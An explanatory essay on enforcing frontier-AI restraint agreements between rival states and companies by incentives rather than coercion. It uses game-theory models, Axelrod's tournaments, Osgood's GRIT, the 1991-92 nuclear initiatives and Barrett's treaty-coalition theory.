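# Enforcing AI agreements among rivals by incentives rather than coercion

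## What does it mean to govern AI when some will not comply?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China lead the rest of the world in building them by a wide margin, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes. Some leaders of the American companies now want governments to prepare limits on the pace of development. Within a country, a regulator can set such limits and a court can punish whoever breaks them. No authority above the United States and China can do the same to them, a condition political scientists call anarchy. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis to explain that each state has a reason to arm whatever the others do, and that anarchy prevents states from making an enforceable deal even though all would gain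 from mutual restraint.

Each side also fears that restraint would hand the lead to the other. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The same month Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Some commentators in China distrust the slowdown itself. Experts in the state newspaper *Global Times* argued that the Americans who want to slow down and those who want to press on both aim to contain China. Their argument is reported by a Russian state outlet, in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), so it is evidence that some people hold this suspicion, not evidence of Beijing's policy. The two governments have opened a dialogue on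 AI risks, but both are still competing for the lead.

Companies face a similar problem. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The US government could impose one rule on all American companies, but no government has authority over both American and Chinese companies.

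Rivals have made agreements under these conditions before, mostly about weapons. In 1961, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the standard definition of arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that serve to make war less likely, limit its violence if it comes, and cut the cost of preparing for it. Egel and Vaynman (2021) complain in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that analysts quote this definition and then forget it. The cooperating parties are enemies, or might become so. They don't need to trust each other's good faith, but each must judge that the other side also sees a benefit.

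The definition depends on both sides having something to gain. Schelling and Halperin held, in a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), that relations with a potential enemy are never pure conflict. Many American policymakers describe the AI race as zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. If they are right, no benefit could bring both sides into an agreement. But they are wrong about at least part of the contest if an AI catastrophe would ruin both countries, and a bargain over that part is then possible.

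### Four ways of not complying

Partial compliance means that some actors keep an agreement while others stay outside it, break it openly or secretly, or leave it. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, can illustrate these differences. As summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. In 2035, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts, they pause work on stronger systems until 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters.

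A third country with cheap electricity has never signed the agreement. It buys chips and invites a company to train a frontier model on its soil. This breaks no promise, because the country has stayed outside the agreement. Arms control has the same gap. Russia, for example, does not participate in the Australia Group, whose members restrict exports that could help make chemical and biological weapons.

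In an open breach, one of the two parties might announce after a military crisis that it is resuming training in a declared cluster, and turn inspectors away while still calling itself a member. The other party would already know about the breach and would have to decide how to respond.

In a secret breach, a party trains a model in a data centre it never declared, on chips it never reported. A trade that could supply such a site already exists. At a House hearing in June 2025, a speaker accused China of smuggling American chips (U.S. Congress, 2025). That would violate American law rather than an agreement, but a party could use the same routes to hide hardware from inspectors. Secret breaches range from a laboratory slightly exceeding its allowance of computing power to a government attempting a breakout, a breach meant to win a decisive lead before the others can respond. The time in which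 the others can still act is the response window.

A party can leave an agreement lawfully and without deceit by giving notice under the withdrawal clause, waiting out the notice period and then starting training. North Korea took roughly this path when it withdrew from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Leaving can be as dangerous as cheating, because a country may prepare while it is still a member. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause that everyone honours, so a party that leaves in the third year has far more computing power than it had on the first day.

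Companies can fail to comply in the same four ways. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators access like an employee's. A competitor could refuse to take part. A company that had agreed could publicly lock the evaluators out, hide a training run from them, or withdraw under the agreement's terms.

### Three kinds of inequality

Rivals rarely start out equal, so the same rule can affect them very differently. The most obvious difference is in capability. Anthropic describes a substantial lead for democracies in computing power, the most important ingredient of a frontier model, though the company is not neutral, since it competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for limits on chip sales to China. Gan uses the example of a follower six months behind the leader, as an illustration rather than an estimate of either country's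 position. A freeze at today's level would preserve that gap while it lasted. The leader would give up the chance to widen its lead, but the follower would be agreeing to stay behind, which helps explain why talk of slowing down can sound like containment in China.

Rivals also differ in how much secrecy they need. An inspector who comes to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may learn what else is there, or how to attack it. Egel and Vaynman describe a trade-off between enough transparency to check compliance and enough secrecy to stay safe, and they count it among the main reasons states fail to agree even when both would benefit. Early in the Cold War, Soviet leaders also feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the system. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders reconsidered how much secrecy they needed, and their position on inspections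 changed too.

With AI, the leader may have more to hide. In Gan's calibration, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of methods developed at the frontier. This figure is a model output that nobody has measured. If it is even roughly right, an inspector who learned how the leading laboratory trains its models could help the follower close much of the gap. A follower would probably worry more about revealing where its clusters are and where its chips came from.

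The two countries' domestic politics also differ. An American president who wanted a pause would have to face Congress and investors, and Axios ties roughly 40 percent of the stock market to the AI boom. Similar pressures have limited what American negotiators will offer in arms control. According to Egel and Vaynman, missile defence has such strong support in both parties that negotiators have worked hard to keep limits on it out of any deal. China's leaders face no contested elections or independent legislature, so they can probably commit faster, but they can also reverse course with less public debate for a rival to observe. Suspicion of the other side's motives makes agreement harder still. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's safety campaign as part of a strategy to strengthen its market position. An official who accepts that view will find it hard to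 defend a concession made in the name of safety.

### Where incentives end and coercion begins

Incentive-based enforcement makes compliance the better choice by offering benefits and withdrawing them after a breach. Coercion threatens or imposes harm that leaves an actor worse off than if there were no agreement. Withdrawing benefits can also leave an actor worse off than it was before the punishment, but that is not coercion unless the actor is also worse off than it would be without the agreement.

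Most philosophical accounts of coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay have used this kind of comparison, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. They start from a baseline, the situation a person was in before somebody made a demand. A robber who makes a victim choose between handing over a wallet and being shot leaves the victim worse off than that baseline. A merchant who raises prices is a harder case, because customers are worse off than they expected to be, yet the merchant is only making a poorer offer. Harry Frankfurt used that example against Nozick, as the course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains. Alan Wertheimer concluded that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is in dispute, a view summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. A world without an agreement is one such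 baseline. It settles some cases quickly, but others remain open because people disagree about what that world would contain.

Members of an agreement could build and share a pool of computing power, and a member that cheats would lose access. This is an incentive rather than coercion because it returns the cheater to where it would have been without the agreement. The one complication is that if a country has closed its own data centres because it could rely on the pool, losing access would leave it worse off than when it started. Such a country would have good reason to ask for some guarantee before closing them.

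It is less clear whether an import ban is coercive. Suppose members refuse to buy AI services from a country that breaks the rules. If the agreement opened their markets to that country, the ban only withdraws a benefit of the agreement. If the country was already selling there before anyone proposed an agreement, the ban takes away something it already had, which makes it coercion by this definition. Members might answer that no country is entitled to customers. This reply, like the one in Frankfurt's merchant example, is reasonable, but it replaces the baseline with a theory of what traders owe one another.

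The dispute is sharpest over export controls. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and it tightened those limits just before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). An American negotiator can say that the controls would exist with or without an agreement, so lifting them would be a benefit and restoring them after a breach would only end that benefit. A Chinese negotiator can say that open trade is the normal state and the controls are the harm. One weakness of the American argument is that a state could make the no-agreement outcome worse in advance, then present relief from its own measures as a benefit.

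Chip controls can enforce an agreement only if China could escape them by complying. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. If Washington would keep the controls for that reason whatever China did, they would give China no incentive to comply. Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among trusted partners and deny them to adversaries. Sharing chips would give the partners an incentive, but denying them would give China one only if it could ever qualify as a partner. The Toda Peace Institute objects to the plan, arguing that a closed group of states cannot contain risks that reach everyone.

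Financial sanctions are usually coercive. Freezing a country's assets because of what it does in its data centres takes away something that no AI agreement gave it. The "snapback" provision in the Iran nuclear deal is an exception. The deal gave Iran relief from existing sanctions and let the other parties restore them if Iran failed to comply. Without the deal, the sanctions would have continued, so snapback withdrew a benefit that the deal had provided. The UN Security Council's earlier decision to impose sanctions on Iran was coercive.

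Sabotage is coercion under any plausible baseline, because a state that wrecks a rival's data centre, by cyberattack or missile, leaves the rival worse off than a failure to agree would. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, holds that a restraint regime probably needs credible deterrence and that military force might be necessary in extreme cases. Others dispute that threats are needed.

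Rewards can also raise a moral problem. The encyclopedia's notes discuss the view that a man coerces his neighbour if he offers, for a fee, to give up a habit the neighbour detests. A country that speeds up a dangerous programme and then asks to be paid to stop is doing much the same. The payment is still an incentive under the definition used here, but the countries that pay it may feel robbed.

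### Why a single round ends in a race

Game theorists have a standard model for two rivals who would both gain from restraint and still fail to achieve it, the prisoner's dilemma. Gan, an economist, applies it to two countries that must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or to advance. Four outcomes are possible for each country. T is its payoff if it advances while the rival holds back, C if both hold back, R if both race, and S if it holds back while the rival advances. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > C > R > S. With Gan's illustrative numbers, one country's payoffs are these:

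| | Rival holds back | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

The calculation assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control over the outcome is worth another 4. The two countries split the 4 evenly unless only one advances, in which case it gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all of this value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, when both pause (C), and 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2, when it alone advances (T). Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

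In the table, if the rival holds back, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by holding back. If the rival advances, the country gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by holding back. The country therefore does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1.0, when each could have had 2.5 if both had held back. Promising beforehand to hold back doesn't change this, because each country still does better by breaking the promise.

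The ordering depends on how dangerous each government believes the race to be, so two governments looking at the same technology may be playing different games. If a lone racer ran a risk of catastrophe above 34 percent, with Gan's other numbers unchanged, T would fall below C. A country that was sure its rival would hold back would then prefer to hold back too, and the problem would become one of reassurance. If instead the risk when both race rose above about 53 percent, R would fall below S. Each country would then rather give way than race against a racing rival, but would hope that the other gave way first, a game known as Chicken. A government that sees no risk of catastrophe is still in a prisoner's dilemma, but it gains only 0.6 from cooperation, the money it saves on development, compared with 1.5 in Gan's baseline.

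R is also what a country gets in a world with no agreement, so it marks the line between incentives and coercion. A penalty is coercion if it pushes a cheater below R. Any smaller penalty only takes back what the cheater gained from cooperation or from cheating. In Gan's example, a court could stop the race by fining each country that advanced more than 0.7, and a lone cheater could lose as much as 2.2 before it fell below R. Incentives would have ample room to work if there were time to apply them. A single round leaves no time, because each country moves once and the cheater already has its 3.2 when the loser learns what happened.

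## When will a rival keep a promise that no one can force it to keep?

Real rivals deal with each other repeatedly, so a country that cheats this year must consider how the other will respond next year. Repetition can produce a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep even without outside enforcement. This can happen even if each round, taken alone, is a prisoner's dilemma, and a few lines of algebra show when.

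### What a cheater stands to lose

Suppose two countries play the game from the previous section every year. A country's payoff each year is T if it races alone, C if both hold back, R if both race and S if it holds back alone. Both hold back until one catches the other cheating, and both race every year after that. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger, because nothing a country does afterwards can restore cooperation.

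The outcome also depends on patience and detection. The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight a country gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A country may have a low δ because its leaders are impatient, or because they doubt that the agreement will survive another year whatever they do. The detection probability, q, is the chance that the other side discovers a breach in the year it happens. For simplicity, we assume that a breach not discovered that year is never discovered. Verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties comply, raises q.

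A country that cheats once gains T − C that year. If the other side catches it, it gets R instead of C in every later year. A loss of C − R every year, starting next year, is worth δ(C − R)/(1 − δ) today. The country suffers that loss only with probability q, so compliance pays if q times the loss is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives the condition:

δq(C − R) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C)

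The same condition applies to a country that plans to cheat every year until it gets caught, so cheating repeatedly is no more attractive than cheating once.

If T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, then T − C and C − R both equal 2 and cancel out, which leaves δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If detection is certain (q = 1), the country complies as long as δ is at least 0.5. If the other side catches only one breach in four (q = 0.25), δ has to be at least 0.8, so the country must be more patient for the agreement to hold.

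Faster checks help for the same reason. A country with an annual discount factor of 0.7 has a factor of only 0.49 over two years. It would therefore cheat if the other side could detect and respond to a breach only every two years, even if the other side were sure to detect every breach. If the other side could respond every six months, the factor would be about 0.84, well above the threshold.

The odds of detection also depend on the size of the breach. Until February 2026 the New START treaty capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, but Russia had stopped supplying data under it years earlier. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes the State Department's assessment of Russia's compliance in 2024. American officials were highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but thought it might have exceeded the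 warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. In the model, q was high for a large violation and low for a small one, which is less worrying if small violations also bring small gains.

False alarms are harder to live with. Let f be the chance that one side wrongly concludes, in a year when nobody has cheated, that the other has. Under grim trigger a single false alarm ends the agreement, so at f = 5 percent it lasts about 20 years on average, however honest the parties are. A country that may lose the benefits anyway also has less reason to protect them. With the same payoffs, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f):

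| Chance of catching a breach in a year | Lowest δ with no false alarms | Lowest δ with a 5% yearly chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.91 | none below 1 |

In the bottom row, an alarm is only twice as likely after a breach as after a year of honest behaviour, so the agreement cannot last, however patient the rivals are.

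### What the condition does not guarantee

Two countries can meet the condition and race anyway. If each expects the other to race whatever happens, holding back gives it S instead of R this year and gains it nothing later. Racing every year is therefore also an equilibrium at every value of δ and q, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course alone. The algebra shows that cooperation can last once both sides expect it, but not how that expectation forms. A written agreement can help even if no court enforces it, because both sides then know what counts as holding back, what counts as a breach and when restraint begins.

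Grim trigger also hurts the country that punishes, which loses C − R a year by racing after a breach. Both sides would then gain by restarting the agreement, and a cheater that expects the victim to see this has less to fear. The penalty still counts as an incentive rather than coercion under the earlier distinction, because it pushes the cheater no lower than R.

A known end date also gives both countries a reason to cheat from the start. In the last year, they have no future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Since both know this, they have none to lose in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. This reasoning fails if the countries don't know when the agreement will end, or if they expect to need each other's cooperation on something else afterwards.

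The argument assumes that the victim of a breach can still compete the next year. Suppose instead that a breach has a probability p of winning the contest for good, which gives the cheater T every year from then on, and that a failed attempt leads to a permanent race. With the same payoffs, compliance now requires δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − p)). If p is zero, the threshold is 0.5 as before. At p = 0.25 it is 0.67, and at p = 0.5 it reaches 1. Above that, even a perfectly patient country would cheat. A patient country cooperates in the ordinary repeated game because it cares about future losses, but it cares just as much about the future gains from a permanent victory. Gan's payoffs for the AI race include such a prize, since a country that advances alone takes all the strategic control. The patience of either government matters less here than whether a real breakout could win that much and whether the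 response window would be long enough to stop it.

### Tit for tat and the false alarm

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for rules that would do well without the finality of grim trigger. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He received fourteen programs, added one that moved at random, and had each pair play 200 rounds. Tit for tat, the shortest program, won. Submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament. The 62 entrants, from six countries, knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, but it won again.

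Tit for tat never cheats first, so the best it can do in any one match is draw. It won on total points because it cooperated profitably with many partners, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. This record might not reassure a government that measures success by its lead over a rival.

The tournaments' conditions also favored cooperation. In the second tournament, each round had a more than 99 percent chance of being followed by another, so δ was above 0.99. Each program also received an accurate record of its opponent's moves. Two governments bargaining over a few generations of AI models would have far fewer rounds and much poorer information.

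A single misreading shows why the information matters. Suppose two countries both use tit for tat and have been holding back. In year 1, analysts in country A mistake an ordinary warehouse in country B for a hidden data centre.

| Year | Country A | Country B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds back, but believes B advanced | holds back | 3, 3 |
| 2 | advances in retaliation | holds back | 5, 0 |
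| 3 | holds back | advances in retaliation | 0, 5 |
| 4 | advances in retaliation | holds back | 5, 0 |

The two countries now take turns punishing each other indefinitely, each believing that it is only responding to the other. Their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. A second mistake could end the cycle, or it could lead both to race every year. Over a very long run with occasional mistakes, the average for two players using tit for tat drops to 2.25, the same as if each chose by coin toss.

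A more forgiving rule can break the cycle, but too much forgiveness invites cheating. Axelrod calculated that tit for two tats, a rule that retaliates only after two breaches in a row, would have won his first tournament. It finished 24th in the second because other programs exploited it. In 1992 the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how often a player can forgive without making cheating profitable. With these payoffs, a country that cheats once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 in the year of the breach and loses 3 the next year if its rival retaliates. Retaliating two times in three is enough to cancel the gain, so the rival can ignore about one apparent breach in three. If it chooses these at random, the cheater can't tell which ones will go unpunished.

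Another remedy is for a country that broke the rules by accident to accept its punishment without retaliating. This would work for a laboratory that had miscounted its chips. It does not help with country B in the table, which did nothing wrong and sees no reason to accept punishment.

Where cooperation comes in degrees, a country can also limit its retaliation. Axelrod suggested answering each breach with a slightly smaller one, perhaps nine-tenths the size. Under that rule, retaliation shrinks to about a third of the size of the original breach after ten exchanges. If a party to an arms agreement hides a few hundred chips, the others can withhold some technical data or delay a shipment while keeping the main limits in force. They should respond more heavily to larger breaches, since a would-be cheater could otherwise decide that a large breach is worth the small penalty.

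### What counts as an equal return

Outside a tournament, the players have no table of payoffs, so they have to agree on what a fair response is. Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and a breach with a matching withdrawal of cooperation. Keohane (1986) argues in *Reciprocity in international relations* that whatever produces cooperation among states must be compatible with each state looking after itself. He distinguishes specific from diffuse reciprocity.

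In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equal value, usually at the same time or in a set order. Two countries that each destroy a hundred missiles under inspection are practising it, and so is anyone who plays tit for tat. It suits rivals because each can see what it gets and can stop if the other does. But the partners must first agree on what is equal, which is difficult when their forces are built differently. Each also has a reason to keep weapons it no longer wants so that it can trade them. And as the false alarm showed, strict matching can turn into a feud.

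Under diffuse reciprocity, the members of a group contribute without demanding an equal return each time, because they expect contributions to even out over the years and across the membership. Trade agreements have combined specific and diffuse reciprocity. Governments bargain over tariffs item by item, then extend each cut to every member. Diffuse reciprocity requires less haggling and can withstand small imbalances, but it depends on a sense of obligation that enemies rarely have, and it allows some members to benefit without contributing. Two hostile powers will probably have to begin with specific exchanges. If those go well, they may become less strict about getting an equal return each time.

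### Moving first

Another weakness of tit for tat is that two players who are already racing will race forever if each copies the other's last move, because neither has any cooperation to copy. One of them has to hold back before receiving anything in return. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that when one party to an exchange acts before the other, it risks exploitation and has to trust its partner.

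In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to reduce tension with very little trust, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces that it will take a series of steps to reduce tension. It states each step publicly, with a date, and invites the other side to make a comparable move of its own choosing. It carries out the step on schedule whether or not the other side has agreed. Every step is small enough that the country can still defend itself and retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps become larger. If the rival tries to exploit a step, the initiator responds firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position, and then resumes the series.

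The payoffs used above, with S = 0, show why this gamble can be worthwhile. A country that holds back for one year while its rival races gets 0 instead of 1. If the rival then matches it and both keep cooperating, it gets 3 instead of 1 every year afterwards, a gain worth 8 today at δ = 0.8. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival responds is at least one in eight. Small steps limit the loss from each failure if the country has overestimated that chance.

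Unlike tit for tat, GRIT continues making conciliatory gestures for a while even if the rival doesn't respond. A suspicious rival is likely to dismiss one gesture as propaganda, and may find a series of them harder to explain away. But persistence also rewards a rival that waits for more. Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States did not match the ban while it lasted, and the Soviet Union eventually resumed testing.

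### The nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992

The largest trial of announced concessions came at the end of the Cold War. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup against Gorbachev. It collapsed within days but left American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. They worried most about tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller warheads intended for use on a battlefield or at sea, because these were spread across a wide territory and easy to move. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were about to become independent with Soviet warheads on their soil.

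President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for ideas on 5 September 1991 and announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives on television on 27 September. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, reconstructs those three weeks partly from interviews with officials who took part. A handful of people in the Pentagon drew up the package without the government's arms control specialists. Negotiators had spent almost a decade on START, the treaty on long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed that July. Some Pentagon officials thought formal negotiation did harm, because each side froze its stocks to avoid giving anything up without getting something in return.

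The package resembled GRIT in most respects, whether or not anyone in the White House had Osgood in mind. Bush announced definite steps, promised to carry them out regardless and invited Moscow to do the same. The challenge to reciprocate was a late addition by civilian staff in the Pentagon. Gorbachev heard the details only hours before the speech. He answered on 5 October with pledges that went further than the most optimistic American officials had expected, and Boris Yeltsin, as president of the new Russia, extended them in January 1992. The main steps were these:

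| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-based tactical | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy the same types and nuclear mines; store air-defence warheads and destroy half of them |
| Naval tactical | Remove from ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy about half | Remove from the same forces; destroy a third |
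| Air-launched tactical | No cut in the bombs already deployed | Destroy half |
| Long-range | Take bombers and some missiles off alert; cancel several new missiles | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert; keep rail-based missiles at their bases |

The two arsenals were too different to match exactly, so the Americans asked for rough equivalents. Only the United States kept bombers ready to take off within minutes, and only the Soviet Union had mobile missiles. Bush therefore took the bombers off alert and asked Gorbachev to keep the mobile missiles in their garrisons. Gorbachev agreed to do so with the missiles carried by rail but not those carried by road. Some of his other concessions were worth less than they appeared. He took Soviet bombers off an alert they weren't routinely on, and he offered to give up submarines that START already required him to retire.

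The two sides did much of what they had promised. American crews stood their bombers down the day after Bush's speech. The United States finished withdrawing its tactical weapons in 1992, and in 2003 it finished destroying the ones it had promised to eliminate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent all the Soviet tactical warheads on their territory to Russia by July 1992, even as the Soviet state was falling apart. By 2001, according to estimates by the researcher Joshua Handler cited in Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, the American tactical stockpile had fallen from 7,165 warheads to 1,670, and Russia's to 3,590 from a Soviet total of between 15,000 and 21,700.

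The width of that last range shows how little outsiders knew about the starting point. The initiatives included no inspections or binding exchange of data, so outsiders had no way to learn more from them. The pledges existed only as televised speeches, so nobody had defined the terms. Many Americans took "central storage" to mean a few depots far from operational bases, but Moscow seems to have meant only that a particular directorate of the defence ministry had custody of the warheads, wherever they were. The two governments agreed to send each other progress reports. Koch writes that Russia's became less and less informative, and that the exchange then stopped. Even the American figures don't match. Washington pledged to eliminate 850 warheads for its Lance missile, but Corin notes that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

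Neither side had the right to send inspectors, who might have settled the matter, so nobody outside the Russian government can say how far Russia kept its word. In 2007, a Russian general said that Russia had cut the weapons by 50 percent in the air force, 60 percent in the missile defence troops and 30 percent on the navy's nuclear submarines. He also said that Russia had committed to removing all of them from its ground forces, which is the pledge most in doubt. By 2020, Washington had concluded that Russia no longer felt bound by that pledge, because the army was fielding short-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. However, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, a later American report found Russia in compliance with the initiatives.

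The sceptics whom Corin cites argue that both countries would have made the cuts without reciprocity. The Russian legislator Alexei Arbatov said in 1999 that the weapons Moscow gave up were obsolete and due for dismantling. Colin Powell, the top American military officer, wanted to get rid of nuclear artillery because it was expensive and troublesome. Naval commanders disliked having nuclear weapons on surface ships, and some foreign ports refused to admit ships that carried them. The officials Koch interviewed call the initiatives a success because Washington had been ready to carry them out alone. That readiness counts against treating the case as proof of reciprocity. If a country prefers to give up a weapon whatever its rival does, it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma over that weapon, and any matching concession is an extra benefit.

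Still, the exchange probably helped. Koch suggests that the newly independent republics might have hesitated to hand over warheads that would enlarge Russia's arsenal, and that they found it much easier to give them up once Moscow had promised to destroy them as part of an arrangement with the United States. The American announcement also gave Gorbachev a reason to act in October 1991, less than three months before he lost office. A year or two later, the same cuts might have involved four nuclear-armed governments instead of one.

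Announced concessions worked quickly for weapons that their owners could do without, but neither government would give up its more valuable weapons on the basis of an announcement alone. Gorbachev proposed that both sides put the nuclear weapons of their frontline air forces into storage, which would have meant withdrawing American bombs from Europe. He also proposed eliminating naval tactical weapons. Yeltsin offered to give up anti-satellite weapons and end the patrols of missile submarines if the United States did the same. The United States accepted none of these offers. When Bush wanted Russia to scrap its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which mattered to both sides, he proposed a treaty. The two countries signed it in 1993 as START II, with verification rules borrowed from START, but it never entered into force.

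The initiatives' speed and informality later became a weakness. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, recommend remembering them because leaders can take such steps without a vote in the legislature. But a successor can abandon the steps just as easily, and neither country had to give notice. According to Koch, several Russian officials have since denied that the pledges bind Moscow, and many reportedly see them as a reminder of a time when their country was weak. In 2026 a storage site for nuclear weapons appeared to be nearing completion in Belarus, which had sent its Soviet tactical warheads away by mid-1992. Yet Russia hasn't rebuilt the old arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 1,794 tactical warheads, though without much confidence in the exact figure. They have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps these warheads mounted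 on their launchers.

The United States and Russia have recently ended up in a similar position with their long-range weapons. When New START expired in February 2026, Russian officials said they would keep to its central limits for as long as the United States did (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The United States rejected the offer and called the treaty a bad deal. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue.

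This kind of restraint is somewhat safer when abandoning it takes a long time. Russia could in theory increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent, and it could arm its bombers within hours or days. But Kristensen and colleagues estimate that fully loading its submarines could take months, and changing the warheads on its land-based missiles several years. The United States would have time to respond to most of that build-up if it noticed, but it no longer has the treaty's data to help it notice.

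## What makes joining an agreement pay better than staying outside?

When two rivals agree to restrain themselves, each knows that if it stops, the other will too. When there are many countries, each can also stay outside the agreement and still be safer because of the others' efforts, which economists call free riding. Members can't easily exclude a free rider from the benefits, because a healthier atmosphere or a lower risk of an AI catastrophe helps every country, whether or not it contributed. International law lets countries decline to join a treaty, although they must comply with any they do join.

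### Why large coalitions shrink

The economist Scott Barrett has studied which treaties can survive this temptation. His *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) gives an example with five identical countries, each deciding whether to cooperate. Suppose cooperating means cutting pollution. A country that cuts loses 4, but every country, including itself, gains 3 from its cut. A country that cuts alone therefore ends up 1 behind. If all five cut, each gains 15 and loses 4, ending up 11 ahead.

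| Countries that cut | Payoff to each that cuts | Payoff to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

A country that leaves a five-member treaty raises its payoff from 11 to 12, as long as the other four carry on. They will, because they get 8 each by carrying on and nothing by giving up. A member also gains by leaving when there are four members or three. With two members, neither gains by leaving, because the other would not keep paying 4 for a benefit of 3, and both would end up with 0. The treaty therefore settles at two members, and the five countries earn a total of 22, compared with 55 if all five were members.

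In this version of the model, Barrett assumes that every country complies with any treaty it signs. The coalition still shrinks, so perfect compliance would not solve the problem.

Now suppose each cut is worth only 1 to each country. If one of the five leaves, the other four only break even by carrying on, so they have no reason to continue. Their threat to stop is therefore believable, so all five stay, but the whole treaty is now worth 5 instead of 55. Barrett finds more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can keep nearly all the world's countries as members only when they gain little by cooperating.

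The difficulty remains even when countries deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that a country that cheats for a year must make amends by cutting alone the next year, while the others don't cut. In a treaty of two, the punisher gets 3 that year instead of the usual 2, so it prefers to punish. In a treaty of five, each punisher gets 3 instead of the usual 11. The cheater knows that the other four would therefore rather forgive it than punish it.

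Karp and Simon (2012) dispute how general this result is. They argue that it depends on the particular formulas used in earlier papers, and they identify conditions under which a large coalition can be stable even when the gains are large. Barrett's model also assumes that countries are identical and can withhold only the cut itself from one another. For frontier AI, the small number of countries involved may help. If restraint by the United States and China would remove most of the danger, their situation is close to the two-country case, where the theory is most favourable.

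### Tipping others into joining

Many treaties take effect only after a stated number of countries have ratified them. If the five-country treaty required all five, each country would earn 11 if all joined and 0 if any refused, so all would join. But if one refused, the other four could drop the clause and still earn 8 each, so a country might refuse in the expectation that they would. Barrett suspects that in most treaties the clause mainly helps governments coordinate, since none has to carry out the treaty until enough others have committed themselves.

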